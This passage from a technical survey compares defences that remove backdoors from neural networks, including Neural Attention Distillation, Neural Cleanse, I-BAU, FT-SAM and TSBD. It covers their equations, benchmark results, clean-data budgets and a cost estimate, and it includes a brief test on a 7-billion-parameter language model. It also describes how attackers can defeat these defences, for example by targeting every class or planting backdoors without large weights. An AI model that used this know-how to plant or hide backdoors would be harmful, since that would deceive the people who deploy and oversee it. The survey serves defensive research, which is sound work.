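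*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) uses a second network to guide the repair instead of deleting neurons. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on the clean set, then freezes its weights. This copy serves as the teacher. The original suspect model, the student, then trains on the same clean images with an extra loss term that encourages it to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher.

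To compare the two, the method reduces each layer's activations to an attention map. A convolutional layer has many channels, each of which is a grid of numbers showing where in the image one detector fired. If $F^l_i$ is the grid for channel $i$ in layer $l$, and there are $C$ channels, the map is

$$\mathcal{A}(F^l) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F^l_i|^2$$

The student, $S$, then minimises the usual classification loss plus its distance from the maps of the teacher, $T$:

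$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{CE}(F_S(x), y) + \beta \sum_{l} \left\| \frac{\mathcal{A}(F_T^l(x))}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_T^l(x))\|_2} - \frac{\mathcal{A}(F_S^l(x))}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_S^l(x))\|_2} \right\|_2\right]$$

The average is over the clean set, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss penalises differences between the student's maps and the teacher's. Dividing each map by its norm removes the overall strength of the layer's response, so the comparison depends only on where the layer responds.

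Li and colleagues found that BadNets had an ASR of 3.8% after matching attention maps, which add the channels together, but 98.4% after matching the raw activations. They argue that clean images barely activate the backdoor neurons, so matching channels one by one does little to change them in the student. A map that combines all the channels passes some gradient to those neurons too.

With 5% of the training data as the clean set, the method cut the average ASR over six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, while plain fine-tuning lowered it only to 37.4%. Average clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. The highest remaining ASR was 19.6%, for the Trojan attack, which builds its trigger from the network's own neurons.

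The method can fail if the teacher still has the backdoor. If fine-tuning barely changed the teacher, its attention maps are almost the same as the student's, and the extra term starts close to zero. Training the student is then little more than plain fine-tuning, which has already failed on the teacher. The extra term can even hinder removal of the backdoor, because a change that weakens the trigger may also move the student's maps away from the teacher's. When Li and colleagues used the untouched backdoored model as the teacher and a fine-tuned one as the student, the ASR fell only slightly.

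Later tests fit this account. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that after distillation the Blended attack still succeeded 97.7% of the time and the SSBA attack 77.4%, both slightly more often than after plain fine-tuning.

The teacher doesn't have to be fully clean. In the original tests, plain fine-tuning left a clean-label attack with a 75.1% success rate, while distillation cut it to 9.2%. The gap was larger for a BadNets variant with the trigger in the middle of the image, at 90.8% against 5.8%. Li and colleagues think that fine-tuning slightly weakens the teacher's response to the trigger and that the attention maps add up these small effects. When training ran for 20 epochs, however, the student began to copy what remained of the teacher's backdoor. They recommend stopping once clean accuracy no longer improves, usually after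 about five epochs.

The original results also benefited from choosing $\beta$ separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. Li and colleagues suggest raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level, which at least needs only clean data.

The training recipe can also reduce clean accuracy. When Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the method to a backdoored traffic sign classifier in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, clean accuracy fell from 97.7% to 15.2%. The recipe flips training images at random, which is harmless for a photograph of a bird but can change what a traffic sign means.

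*Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) builds on this method by also making the student match how the attention maps relate to one another. In their best results, they report an ASR 94.85% lower than with the original method and clean accuracy 3.23% higher.

### Neural Cleanse

If the missing trigger is the problem, the defender can try to reconstruct it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, did this with trigger inversion. For each class $t$, the defender looks for a small patch that makes the network assign clean images to $t$:

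$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\ell\left(f\left((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta\right),\, t\right)\right] + \lambda\|m\|_1$$

Here $\Delta$ is the pattern, $m$ is a mask with values between 0 and 1 that sets which pixels the pattern covers, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The last term penalises large masks, which steers the search towards small patches. Covering enough of the image can produce any class, but a smaller patch is enough for a class with a backdoor. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the defender treats it as the attacker's target and its patch as a stand-in for the trigger.

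The defender then adds the patch to clean images, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes the network on them. For example, a bird with the patch keeps the label "bird". This reverses the attacker's poisoning, which paired the trigger with a false label. The defender therefore needs the clean set both to find the patch and to train against it.

The method works well when its guess about the trigger is right. When Zeng and colleagues tested it in 2021 with 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, it cut the ASR of BadNets from 98.3% to 8.8%. The ASR of Blended, whose trigger covers the whole image, fell only to 34.0%. The method is also slow because its search runs once for every class. Defending a ten-class CIFAR-10 model took an average of 385 seconds, and defending a 43-class traffic-sign model took an average of 1,865 seconds.

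An attacker can break the comparison between classes by targeting many of them. Zeng and colleagues tried a backdoor that moved every triggered image to the next class, so that no class stood out. The attack success rate fell only from 85.0% to 82.9%. With seven triggers for seven of the ten classes, the search found nothing.

Inversion methods of this type also need the trigger to be a fixed pattern of pixels. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out that these methods miss triggers such as a change in the image's style, which no single patch can reproduce.

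When Neural Cleanse's search finds no suspicious class, it leaves the model unchanged. This happened with Blended in tests by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, where clean accuracy and ASR were identical before and after. Results can also differ sharply between runs. Wei, Zhang and colleagues reported an ASR of 1.4% after Neural Cleanse for LF, another overlay attack. Zhu and colleagues used the same benchmark's default settings and the same type of network, but their LF model kept its original ASR of 99.1%.

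Even a perfect reconstruction of the trigger may not fully remove a backdoor. Li, Lyu and colleagues retrained a model with a clean-label backdoor on correctly labelled images carrying the attacker's actual trigger, and the ASR fell from 99.2% to 25.2%. With a trigger recovered by MESA, another inversion method, it fell to 31.2%. For BadNets, retraining with either trigger brought the ASR below 5%. So some of the backdoor behaviour that survives these defences is due to the retraining step, and better trigger inversion wouldn't remove it.

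### Searching for the pattern while training

Neural Cleanse finds a pattern and then trains against it. But training changes the network, and a different pattern may then work. I-BAU, short for Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning, treats the search and the repair as a single problem. This is the formulation in the 2021 paper by Zeng and colleagues:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le R}\; J(\theta,\delta), \quad\text{where}\quad J(\theta,\delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right]$$

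The average is over the clean set. The inner step searches for a pattern $\delta$, no larger than $R$, that maximises the error on the true labels when added to every clean image. The outer step changes the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. Because the search doesn't aim at a particular wrong class, the defender doesn't need to know which classes the attacker targets, or how many.

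I-BAU resembles adversarial training, a standard defence against small perturbations that can fool a model that has no backdoor. But I-BAU uses one perturbation for all images, rather than finding a separate one for each as adversarial training does, because a simple trigger also works on every image.

Simply alternating between the two steps turned out to be unstable. Over 20 runs, Zeng and colleagues found that the ASR fell slowly and erratically. They traced part of this to the gradient. If $\delta(\theta)$ is the pattern that the search finds for weights $\theta$, the full gradient of the loss is

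$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\delta(\theta)) + \left(\nabla\delta(\theta)\right)^{T}\nabla_\delta J(\theta,\delta(\theta))$$

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the left term, which treats the pattern as fixed. The right term accounts for how the pattern would change as the weights change. It is zero if the search has reached an exact peak, where the slope $\nabla_\delta J$ is zero, but in practice the search stops early, so the term matters. I-BAU estimates it with an iterative solver and updates the weights using the sum of the two terms.

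In the original tests, with 20% poisoning and 5,000 clean images, I-BAU left ASRs between 3.4% and 18.3% across eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and lowered clean accuracy by one to six points. It was also fast, taking 6.8 seconds on average to get the ASR below 20%. The comparison with other defences was a little artificial, though, because Zeng and colleagues reported the CIFAR-10 results at the point where accuracy had dropped to about the level of the most effective rival, and a real defender wouldn't know where that point was.

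I-BAU worked poorly on larger images. In Zhu and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet tests, the average ASR after I-BAU was 60.5%, and the ASR for BadNets, usually among the easiest attacks to remove, stayed at 95.9%. They suspect that larger images make the min-max problem harder to solve. The limit on the pattern's size could also contribute. Zeng and colleagues capped the Euclidean length of the whole pattern at 10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pattern spread evenly over the image can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.18, but each of the 12,288 values in a Tiny-ImageNet image by only about 0.09.

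The formulation also assumes that one pattern, added to any image, will trigger the backdoor. Wei, Zhang and colleagues argue that this gives no guarantee against sample-specific triggers or warps. Their method, Shared Adversarial Unlearning, returns to a separate perturbation for each image but applies stricter criteria for which perturbations to train against.

Wei and colleagues start with two copies of the suspect model, one left unchanged and one that the defender repairs. Suppose the unchanged model classifies an image of a bird with the trigger as an airplane. If the backdoor still works in the repaired model, that model also classifies the image as an airplane. Any triggered image that still works must therefore make both models give the same wrong label. They call images that do this shared adversarial examples. A perturbation that causes an error only in the repaired model, or different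 errors in the two models, can't be a working trigger, and training against it would reduce accuracy for no benefit.

For each clean image $x_i$, the method looks for a perturbation $\epsilon_i$ that fools both models and keeps their predictions similar. It then updates the repaired model to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\{\mathcal{L}_{cl}(x_i,y_i;\theta) - \mathbb{I}(\tilde{y}_i\neq y_i)\log\left(1-p_{\tilde{y}_i}(x_i+\epsilon_i;\theta)\right)\right\}$$

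where $\tilde{y}_i$ is the untouched model's answer for the perturbed image, and $p_{\tilde{y}_i}$ is the probability that the repaired model gives to the same answer. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the untouched model was wrong and 0 otherwise. If the untouched model calls the perturbed bird an airplane and the repaired model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 2.3. At a probability of 0.1, it is about 0.1.

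With a clean set of 5% of the training data, this left Blended on CIFAR-10 with an ASR of 6.1% and clean accuracy of 91.0%, down from 93.5%. But the objective only requires the repaired model's answer to differ from the backdoored model's, so it can still be wrong. Only 64.9% of the triggered Blended images were classified correctly, and about 29% went to wrong classes other than the target. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ASR of Blended was 0.06%, but the trigger still caused errors, with robust accuracy at 25.3%, half the clean accuracy.

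The search also lets each pixel value change by at most 0.2. Wei and colleagues found that the method removed WaNet on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny-ImageNet. They blame the limit, because the largest pixel change caused by WaNet's warp averaged 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.35 on Tiny-ImageNet. That explanation is plausible for WaNet but can't be a general rule, because the white square in BadNets changes dark pixels by far more than 0.2, and the method removed the BadNets backdoor on both datasets.

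### FT-SAM

FT-SAM fine-tunes the model without trying to find the trigger. Zhu and colleagues found that, in the last convolutional layer of models with ten different backdoors, the neurons whose activations changed most when the trigger appeared also tended to have the largest weights. Plain fine-tuning hardly changed the size of these weights, so the team wanted a form of fine-tuning that would change large weights more than small ones.

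They adapted sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, a training method designed to help networks do better on new data. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss. SAM looks for weights where the loss stays low even after a small change in the worst direction. FT-SAM solves

$$\min_{w}\; \max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(f_{w+\epsilon}(x),\,y\right)\right]$$

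over the clean set. Here $\epsilon$ is a change to the weights $w$, unlike in I-BAU, where the change is to the image. The matrix $T_w$ has the absolute values of the weights on its diagonal, and $\rho$ limits the size of the change.

Each training step first computes the ordinary gradient $g$ on a batch of clean images. It then makes the temporary change

$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{T_w^2\, g}{\|T_w\, g\|_2}$$

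computes the gradient again at $w+\epsilon$, and uses this new gradient to update the original weights. Because of the factor $T_w^2$, the temporary change grows with the square of the weight. If two weights have the same gradient but sizes of 2 and 0.2, the larger one changes 100 times as much. A network that depends heavily on a few large weights suffers badly from such a change, so training pushes it to shrink them and spread the work more evenly.

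The second gradient also helps when the model already fits the clean set and the ordinary gradient is tiny. The loss is higher at the disturbed weights, and Zhu and colleagues measured much larger gradients there, especially for neurons tied to the backdoor.

FT-SAM makes only a small change to the training loop. With 5% of the training data, it cut the average attack success rate over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 95.7% to 2.5%, while plain fine-tuning cut it to 38.8%. Clean accuracy was about the same for both. On Tiny-ImageNet, FT-SAM reduced the average attack success rate to 1.2% but lowered accuracy by about four points.

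The link between large weights and backdoors is only an observation from these attacks. An attacker who controls the training could try to plant a backdoor without large weights, and the method's rationale would then no longer hold. Zhu and colleagues set the limit $\rho$ to 2 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for the other datasets. They report that a wide range of values works, but that small ones may leave hard-to-remove backdoors such as Blended and LF in place.

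Pruning the network before FT-SAM, by deleting neurons that have low activation on clean images, weakened the defence in several cases. The clean-label attack had an attack success rate (ASR) of 33.8% after pruning and FT-SAM, compared with 3.5% after FT-SAM alone. For the LF attack, adding pruning raised the ASR from 3.8% to 17.4%.

### TSBD

Two-Stage Backdoor Defense, or TSBD, the 2024 method from Lin and colleagues, returns to the idea of removing part of the network, but chooses the part differently. The defender first makes a copy of the model forget its ordinary task by training it to maximise the loss on the clean set. This continues until clean accuracy drops to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. The defender then adds up how much the weights of each neuron changed:

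$$\text{NWC}_k = \sum_{i}\left|\theta^{ul}_{ki} - \theta^{bd}_{ki}\right|$$

Here $\theta^{bd}_{ki}$ is weight $i$ of neuron $k$ in the backdoored model, and $\theta^{ul}_{ki}$ is the same weight after the forgetting step. The neurons whose weights change most are suspected of carrying the backdoor.

Lin and colleagues found that making a model forget clean images changes largely the same neurons as making it forget triggered images, which a real defender can't do. This is why forgetting clean images can reveal something about the trigger. They think the overlap occurs because backdoor neurons can produce very strong activations. Raising these further drowns out the signals the model uses to classify clean images, so it is an easy way to ruin clean accuracy.

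Next, the defender goes back to the original backdoored model and takes the 15% of neurons with the largest changes. The defender then pools the weights of those neurons and zeroes the 70% that changed most. Deleting whole neurons instead hurt clean accuracy more in the researchers' comparison.

The zeroed model then needs fine-tuning to recover its accuracy, and this can bring the backdoor back. For Blended, zeroing cut the ASR to 0% and left clean accuracy at 82.7%. Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy to 91.4% but also raised the ASR to 6.4%. To limit this, TSBD penalises large gradients during fine-tuning:

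$$\mathcal{L}_{ft}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{ce}(\theta) + \lambda\left\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{ce}(\theta)\right\|_2$$

Lin and colleagues added this penalty because neurons in backdoored models had larger gradients than those in clean models. With the penalty, the Blended model reached 91.6% accuracy and an ASR of 2.6%. So the zeroing removed the backdoor, and the penalty helped keep it from returning during the repair.

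Computing the penalty exactly would be expensive, so the method approximates its gradient as

$$(1-\alpha)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{ce}(\theta) + \alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{ce}\left(\theta + r\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_{ce}(\theta)}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{ce}(\theta)\|_2}\right)$$

with $r = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.7$. This is very close to FT-SAM. The second gradient comes from weights that the method has temporarily moved in the direction that raises the loss. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula would be standard SAM, without the extra emphasis on large weights. The two papers give different reasons, one about the size of weights and the other about the size of gradients, but they end up with nearly the same training step.

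Against eight attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, TSBD used 5% of the training data and cut the average ASR from 97.3% to 2.2%. Average clean accuracy rose from 91.3% to 91.7%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ASR fell to 1.0% and accuracy dropped by about two points. The method also did little harm to models without a backdoor, which is important because a defender may not know whether a model has one.

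TSBD was less effective at a poisoning rate of 1%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the backdoor neurons stand out less at this rate when the model unlearns its clean task. Plain fine-tuning is also less effective on lightly poisoned models.

The table lists each method's assumptions. All seven also need correctly labelled clean data, because they all include ordinary supervised training.

| Method | Assumption about the trigger or backdoor | Assumption about the target labels | Clean set and its use |
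|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | The backdoor uses neurons that are quiet on clean inputs, or shares neurons that fine-tuning will change | None | Held-out data, to rank neurons, check accuracy and fine-tune |
| Neural Attention Distillation | Fine-tuning weakens the trigger at least a little in the teacher | None | 5% of the training data, to train the teacher and then the student |
| Neural Cleanse | A small, fixed pattern works on every image | The attacker targets only a few classes | 5,000 images in the 2021 tests, to find the pattern and train against it |
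| I-BAU | One pattern of limited size works when added to any image | None | 5,000 images, to find the pattern and train against it |
| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | The trigger changes each image by a limited amount, but can differ between images | Basic version assumes one target class, with an extension to several | 5% of the training data, to find perturbations and train against them |
| FT-SAM | Neurons tied to the backdoor have large weights | None | 5% of the training data, to fine-tune |
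| TSBD | Neurons tied to the backdoor change most when the model forgets clean data | None | 5% of the training data, to find the neurons and then fine-tune |

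## How much clean data and training are needed

The usual clean set is 5% of the training data, as in the BackdoorBench tests. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) calls this typical but warns that such data may not always be available.

The same percentage can mean very different amounts of work. For CIFAR-10, 5% is 2,500 images, or 250 per class. For ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, it is about 64,000 images, but only 64 per class. Someone who has downloaded a model may not know how large its training set was.

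### Large datasets

Schneider and colleagues tested four defences on ImageNet-1K using about 12,800 clean images, or 1% of the dataset. Their universal backdoor has a separate trigger for each of the 1,000 classes, so the attacker can choose which wrong class the model predicts. With 2,000 poisoned images (0.16% of the data), the attack success rate (ASR) was 80.1%. Plain fine-tuning lowered it to 70.3%, Fine-Pruning to 73.5%, Neural Cleanse to 70.1% and Neural Attention Distillation to 73.9%. When the attacker poisoned 5,000 images or more, none of the four lowered the ASR by more than one percentage point.

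The researchers then tested how much clean data plain fine-tuning needed to remove the 2,000-image version completely without lowering clean accuracy by more than 2%. It needed about 40% of the dataset, or 512,466 images, which they point out is more than most victims could check by hand. Even 1% of their largest dataset, which has 7.8 million images in 6,000 classes, would mean inspecting over 78,000 images, more than the entire CIFAR-100 or GTSRB traffic sign dataset.

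The 40% figure comes from one network and one attack with a very low poisoning rate. Such low rates make plain fine-tuning less effective on smaller datasets too. The learning rate was only 0.001. A higher learning rate or a method such as FT-SAM might work with much less data, but Schneider and colleagues didn't test that. Their result shows that a defence that works with 2,500 small images won't necessarily work with the same percentage, or less, of a large dataset.

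### More data or more training

Xu and colleagues varied the amount of clean data on CIFAR-10 and kept the rest of the defence fixed. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks with a BadNets backdoor and ten matching networks without one, to measure how much a defence lowers accuracy when there is no backdoor to remove. In the table, a run counts as cleared if the defence brought the backdoored network's ASR to 5% or less. Fine-pruning deleted 30% of the channels in the larger layers, and plain fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.02.

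| Clean set | Images | Fine-pruning: accuracy cost without a backdoor (points) | Fine-pruning: runs cleared | Plain fine-tuning: accuracy cost without a backdoor (points) | Plain fine-tuning: runs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 3.79 | 9 of 10 | 0.28 | 0 of 10 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 3.19 | 10 of 10 | 0.57 | 1 of 10 |
| 2.5% | 1,250 | 2.88 | 10 of 10 | 0.67 | 1 of 10 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 2.17 | 9 of 9 | 0.97 | 1 of 10 |
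| 10% | 5,000 | 1.72 | 9 of 9 | 1.06 | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 1.21 | 10 of 10 | 0.72 | 6 of 10 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 0.28 | 9 of 9 | −0.08 | 10 of 10 |

Fine-pruning removed this backdoor with almost any amount of clean data, and more data mainly helped the fine-tuning step restore the accuracy lost by deleting channels. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues deleted 60% of a clean network's channels and then retrained it. Accuracy fell by 27.8 points when they retrained with 1% of the data and by 1.1 points when they used all of it.

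In five defence papers that Xu and colleagues audited, the defences lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.6 points, leaving out apparent gains. Changing the budget of a single defence produces nearly the same range, so papers that don't report the budget are hard to compare on accuracy.

Whether plain fine-tuning worked depended on the amount of clean data. But every run lasted ten epochs, so a network fine-tuned on all the data received about 100 times as many weight updates as one fine-tuned on 1%. Xu and colleagues say the drop in accuracy varied because of the amount of training, not the amount of data, but these runs can't separate the two because both increase together.

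Extra updates alone are unlikely to remove a backdoor. Schneider and colleagues ran plain fine-tuning for 5,000 steps of 128 images each, or 50 passes over their 12,800 clean images, and the backdoor survived. But their learning rate of 0.0005 was very low, so those steps may not have changed the weights much.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters, using five dataset sizes from 250 to 4,000 examples. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor at every size. It also lowered the score of the version without a backdoor on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 7.5 to 14.4 points, with no trend across dataset sizes. They ran each size only once and training was unstable in two runs, so this is weak evidence about how much data language models need.

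### Object detection

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each one. A backdoor can make it mislabel an object or miss it. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, designed a defence for both cases. It picks one object in each clean image and searches for a small perturbation inside that object's box that changes its label or hides it from the detector. The defender then trains the detector to find and label the object correctly despite the perturbation, with an extra loss that covers only the predictions for that object.

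The main tests used about 5% of the training data as clean data: 500 images for Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and 100 for MTSD, a set of street scenes with traffic signs. The new method's median attack success rate (ASR) was 16.3% on Pascal VOC and 3.7% on MTSD, compared with 94.5% and 65.3% for the best of the older defences, which included FT-SAM. With a quarter of the clean data (roughly 125 and 25 images), the new method's median ASR rose to 26.9% and 10.8%.

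Those are good results for so few images, but the defence lowered the detector's score on clean images by up to 10% of its original value. It was also weaker against attacks that make objects disappear, which the medians don't show. For these attacks, the ASR at the 5% budget was 37.9% on Pascal VOC and 25.1% on MTSD. Preparing 500 images is also more work than it sounds, because someone has to draw and label a box for every object.

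### Defences for a handful of images

Some researchers have designed methods for a defender with only one image per class. Retraining all the weights freely on so little data is risky, because the network can fit these few images perfectly and lose most of what it learned before. These methods mostly weaken or delete existing parts of the network instead.

Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, first reconstruct a trigger by trigger inversion, much as Neural Cleanse does. They add it to the few clean images and work out how much each neuron contributes to the attack, using the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among the players in a cooperative game. For neuron $i$ in a network with $n$ neurons, it is

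$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{O}\left[m(S_i(O)\cup\{i\}) - m(S_i(O))\right]$$

Here $O$ is an order for deleting the neurons, $S_i(O)$ is the set of neurons that come after $i$ in that order, and $m$ is the ASR of the reconstructed trigger when only the listed neurons remain. The bracket is the drop in ASR from deleting neuron $i$, and the formula averages this drop over all orders.

Suppose a backdoor works as long as either of two neurons is present. Deleting just one of them from the full network changes nothing, so a test of single neurons would miss both. The Shapley calculation credits whichever neuron is deleted second with the whole drop in attack success rate (ASR), from 100% to 0%, so each neuron's value averages 50% over the two orders. Guan and colleagues estimate the values from about 50 deletion orders, since trying them all is impossible, and skip the rest of an order once the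 ASR is low. They then delete the highest-scoring neurons, about 1% of the total, and fine-tune on the available images.

With ten clean CIFAR-10 images, this defence cut the attack success rate (ASR) of BadNets from 99.6% to 0.06% and lowered clean accuracy only from 86.1% to 85.6%. Fine-Pruning with the same ten images reduced accuracy to 35.4%, and Neural Cleanse left the ASR at 46.3%. A version of the defence that uses images reconstructed from the network itself, and so needs no clean images, lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points.

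Shapley pruning depends on the trigger search. The reconstructed triggers still led to the right neurons even though they differed from the real ones in shape and colour. The method also removed Input-Aware and WaNet backdoors in one test each. But it assumes that the attacker's target is the class with the smallest reconstructed trigger, which poorly suits an attack on every class, like the universal backdoor.

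Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, avoid having to identify a target class. They keep the original weights $\theta$ and multiply each one by a number between 0 and 1. These numbers form a mask $m$, which the defender trains:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d}\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_{m\odot\theta}(x),y)\right] + \beta\max_{\|\Delta\|_1\le\tau}\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f_{m\odot\theta}(x+\Delta),y)\right] + \gamma\|m\|_1$$

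The first term preserves clean accuracy. With the second, the defender searches for a pattern $\Delta$ that causes errors on the clean images, then reduces the weights that respond to it. The last term pushes the mask towards zero. The method is close to I-BAU, except that the defender can only shrink weights, which makes overfitting less likely.

With 5,000 clean images, I-BAU and weight masking both removed BadNets from a ResNet-18. With 50 images, I-BAU left the attack success rate at 98.9%, while weight masking reduced it to 11.4%, about chance level in this test. With one image per class, weight masking still reduced the success rates of all five attacks in the main comparison to between 8.7% and 10.7%, but accuracy fell from about 88% to between 70% and 78%. Chai and Chen leave open whether an attacker who knows about weight masking could defeat it.

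A later comparison doesn't support their results. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) tested ten defences against eight attacks, with four networks, three datasets and three poisoning rates. They also proposed their own method, which learns a mask together with its inverse. The mask is meant to remove the backdoor and keep the ordinary task, and the inverse is meant to do the opposite, while both share most of the network. The table gives the median ASR and then the median reduction in clean accuracy, both in per cent.

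| Method | 2 images per class | 10 images per class | 100 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 29.5 / 3.2 | 6.0 / 6.2 | 12.4 / 0.4 |
| Adversarial weight masking | 79.0 / 0.0 | 74.7 / 0.0 | 66.5 / 0.4 |
| Invertible masks | 5.6 / 17.3 | 4.7 / 9.8 | 4.2 / 6.5 |
| FT-SAM | 4.6 / 19.0 | 4.8 / 3.6 | 3.3 / 0.0 |
| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | 1.9 / 23.5 | 2.0 / 11.6 | 2.3 / 4.5 |

Weight masking lost almost no accuracy and removed few backdoors, which suggests that it hardly changed the network in most of these runs. The settings may have been too weak for the new networks and datasets. The comparison didn't include Shapley pruning.

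With two images per class, every method that reliably removed the backdoor lost about a fifth of the clean accuracy. With ten, FT-SAM lost only 3.6%, less than invertible masks, the method designed for scarce data. Invertible masks restored the correct answer on triggered images more often with both two and ten images per class. With a hundred, FT-SAM lost no clean accuracy, but a hundred images per class is 2% of CIFAR-10 and 20% of Tiny-ImageNet, so it isn't always a small clean set.

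### Training time

Fine-tuning takes little computation compared with the original training. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned for 50 epochs on 5% of the data. For CIFAR-10, that means processing 125,000 images, counting repeats. Training the backdoored network took 100 epochs on the full set, or 5 million images, so fine-tuning processed about 2.5% as many. Schneider and colleagues fine-tuned for 5,000 steps on ImageNet-1K, which amounts to 640,000 images, less than 1% of the number processed in the original training run.

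Methods that search for triggers or perturbations take longer. Using a single graphics card (GPU) on a traffic sign network, Guan and colleagues spent 671 seconds on trigger inversion and 586 seconds on the Shapley estimates, compared with 705 seconds for Neural Cleanse. Schneider and colleagues set Neural Cleanse to 200 search steps per class, which comes to 200,000 steps for the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K.

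### Choosing the settings

A defender rarely finds the right settings on the first try, so the training in a single run usually understates the total needed. Choosing settings by clean accuracy can mislead the defender, as it could with Distance-Driven Detoxification. In Xu and colleagues' tests with 5% clean data, plain fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.02 removed the backdoor from two of eight networks and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points in those two. A rate of 0.05 removed it from all eight but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, so a defender judging by clean accuracy alone would choose 0.02.

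The same thing happened when Xu and colleagues tried 17 fine-tuning configurations on a language model. Nine brought the attack success rate (ASR) to 5% or less, but each of these lowered the MMLU score by at least 5.4 points. Six others lowered the score by less than that, and all six left the ASR between 44% and 96%.

Some published results avoid this problem by using the ASR to choose settings. Adversarial Neuron Pruning deletes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes, and it needs a threshold for how many to delete. BackdoorBench tries several thresholds and picks the one with the lowest ASR on triggered test images. When Xu and colleagues replaced this with a rule that never uses ASR, the method's accuracy loss on a network without a backdoor rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points. In their own implementation, they deleted as many neurons as they could without losing more than two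 points of accuracy, and this removed the backdoor from only three of 14 networks.

Iwahana and colleagues' method has two settings that change with the dataset. For each class, the method calculates the smallest shift in the network's last-layer features that would move every clean image into that class. If one class needs an unusually small shift, the method treats it as the attacker's target and trains the network to give correct answers despite the shift. The first setting is the cut-off for flagging a class, which was 2 standard deviations below the mean for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and 3.5 for Tiny-ImageNet. A clean Tiny-ImageNet model had a class 2.45 standard deviations below the mean, so the CIFAR-10 cut-off would have wrongly flagged it. The second setting is the weight on the repair term in training, which was 0.5 for CIFAR-10, 2.0 for traffic signs and 0.1 for Tiny-ImageNet.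 Someone with one suspect model and no clean one to compare it with would have to guess both settings.

One way around this is to plant a known backdoor in a similar model and choose the settings that remove it. Schneider and colleagues used settings that earlier researchers had tuned this way against BadNets on ImageNet-1K, but those settings barely affected the universal backdoor.

A very small clean set also makes clean accuracy hard to measure. If a model's true accuracy is 92%, an estimate from 2,500 images has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. The error rises to 1.2 points with 500 images and nearly 9 with ten. A defender with one image per class might not notice the accuracy losses that Chai and Chen report.

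### The cost for a small team

Suppose a small team has downloaded a ResNet-18 classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes and wants a clean set of the usual size, 5% of the training set. The wages, prices and speeds in this example are assumptions. The team already has 64,000 candidate images with proposed labels, from a source unrelated to the model's training data. Two people check each image, spending ten seconds each. That takes about 356 hours of work in total and costs about $10,700 at $30 an hour.

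The team keeps 4,000 of the images for measuring accuracy and fine-tunes on the other 60,000 for 50 epochs. A GPU that processes 1,000 images a second finishes one run in 50 minutes. Trying 20 settings takes about 17 hours, which costs $33 at $2 an hour. FT-SAM computes two gradients per step, so it would roughly double the GPU time and cost. An engineer who spends three days on the work at $60 an hour adds $1,440. The total is about $12,200, and labelling accounts for nearly nine-tenths of it.

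At the same speed, training this network from scratch for 90 epochs would take 32 hours and cost $64. So for a model this small, the team is fine-tuning because it doesn't have 1.28 million images it trusts, not to save GPU time. If it needed the 512,466 images that plain fine-tuning took to remove the universal backdoor, checking them would cost about $85,000.

Checking the images costs much less for a narrower task. For a classifier with 43 kinds of traffic sign, 100 images per class is 4,300 images. Two people could check them in about 24 hours of combined work for $720.

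## When the clean set is poisoned, unlabelled or missing

Checking every image by hand is expensive, and people still miss some poisoned images. A handful of these can make a defence fail.

### What "clean" has to mean

A clean set has to be free of the trigger, correctly labelled and reasonably close to the model's original training data.

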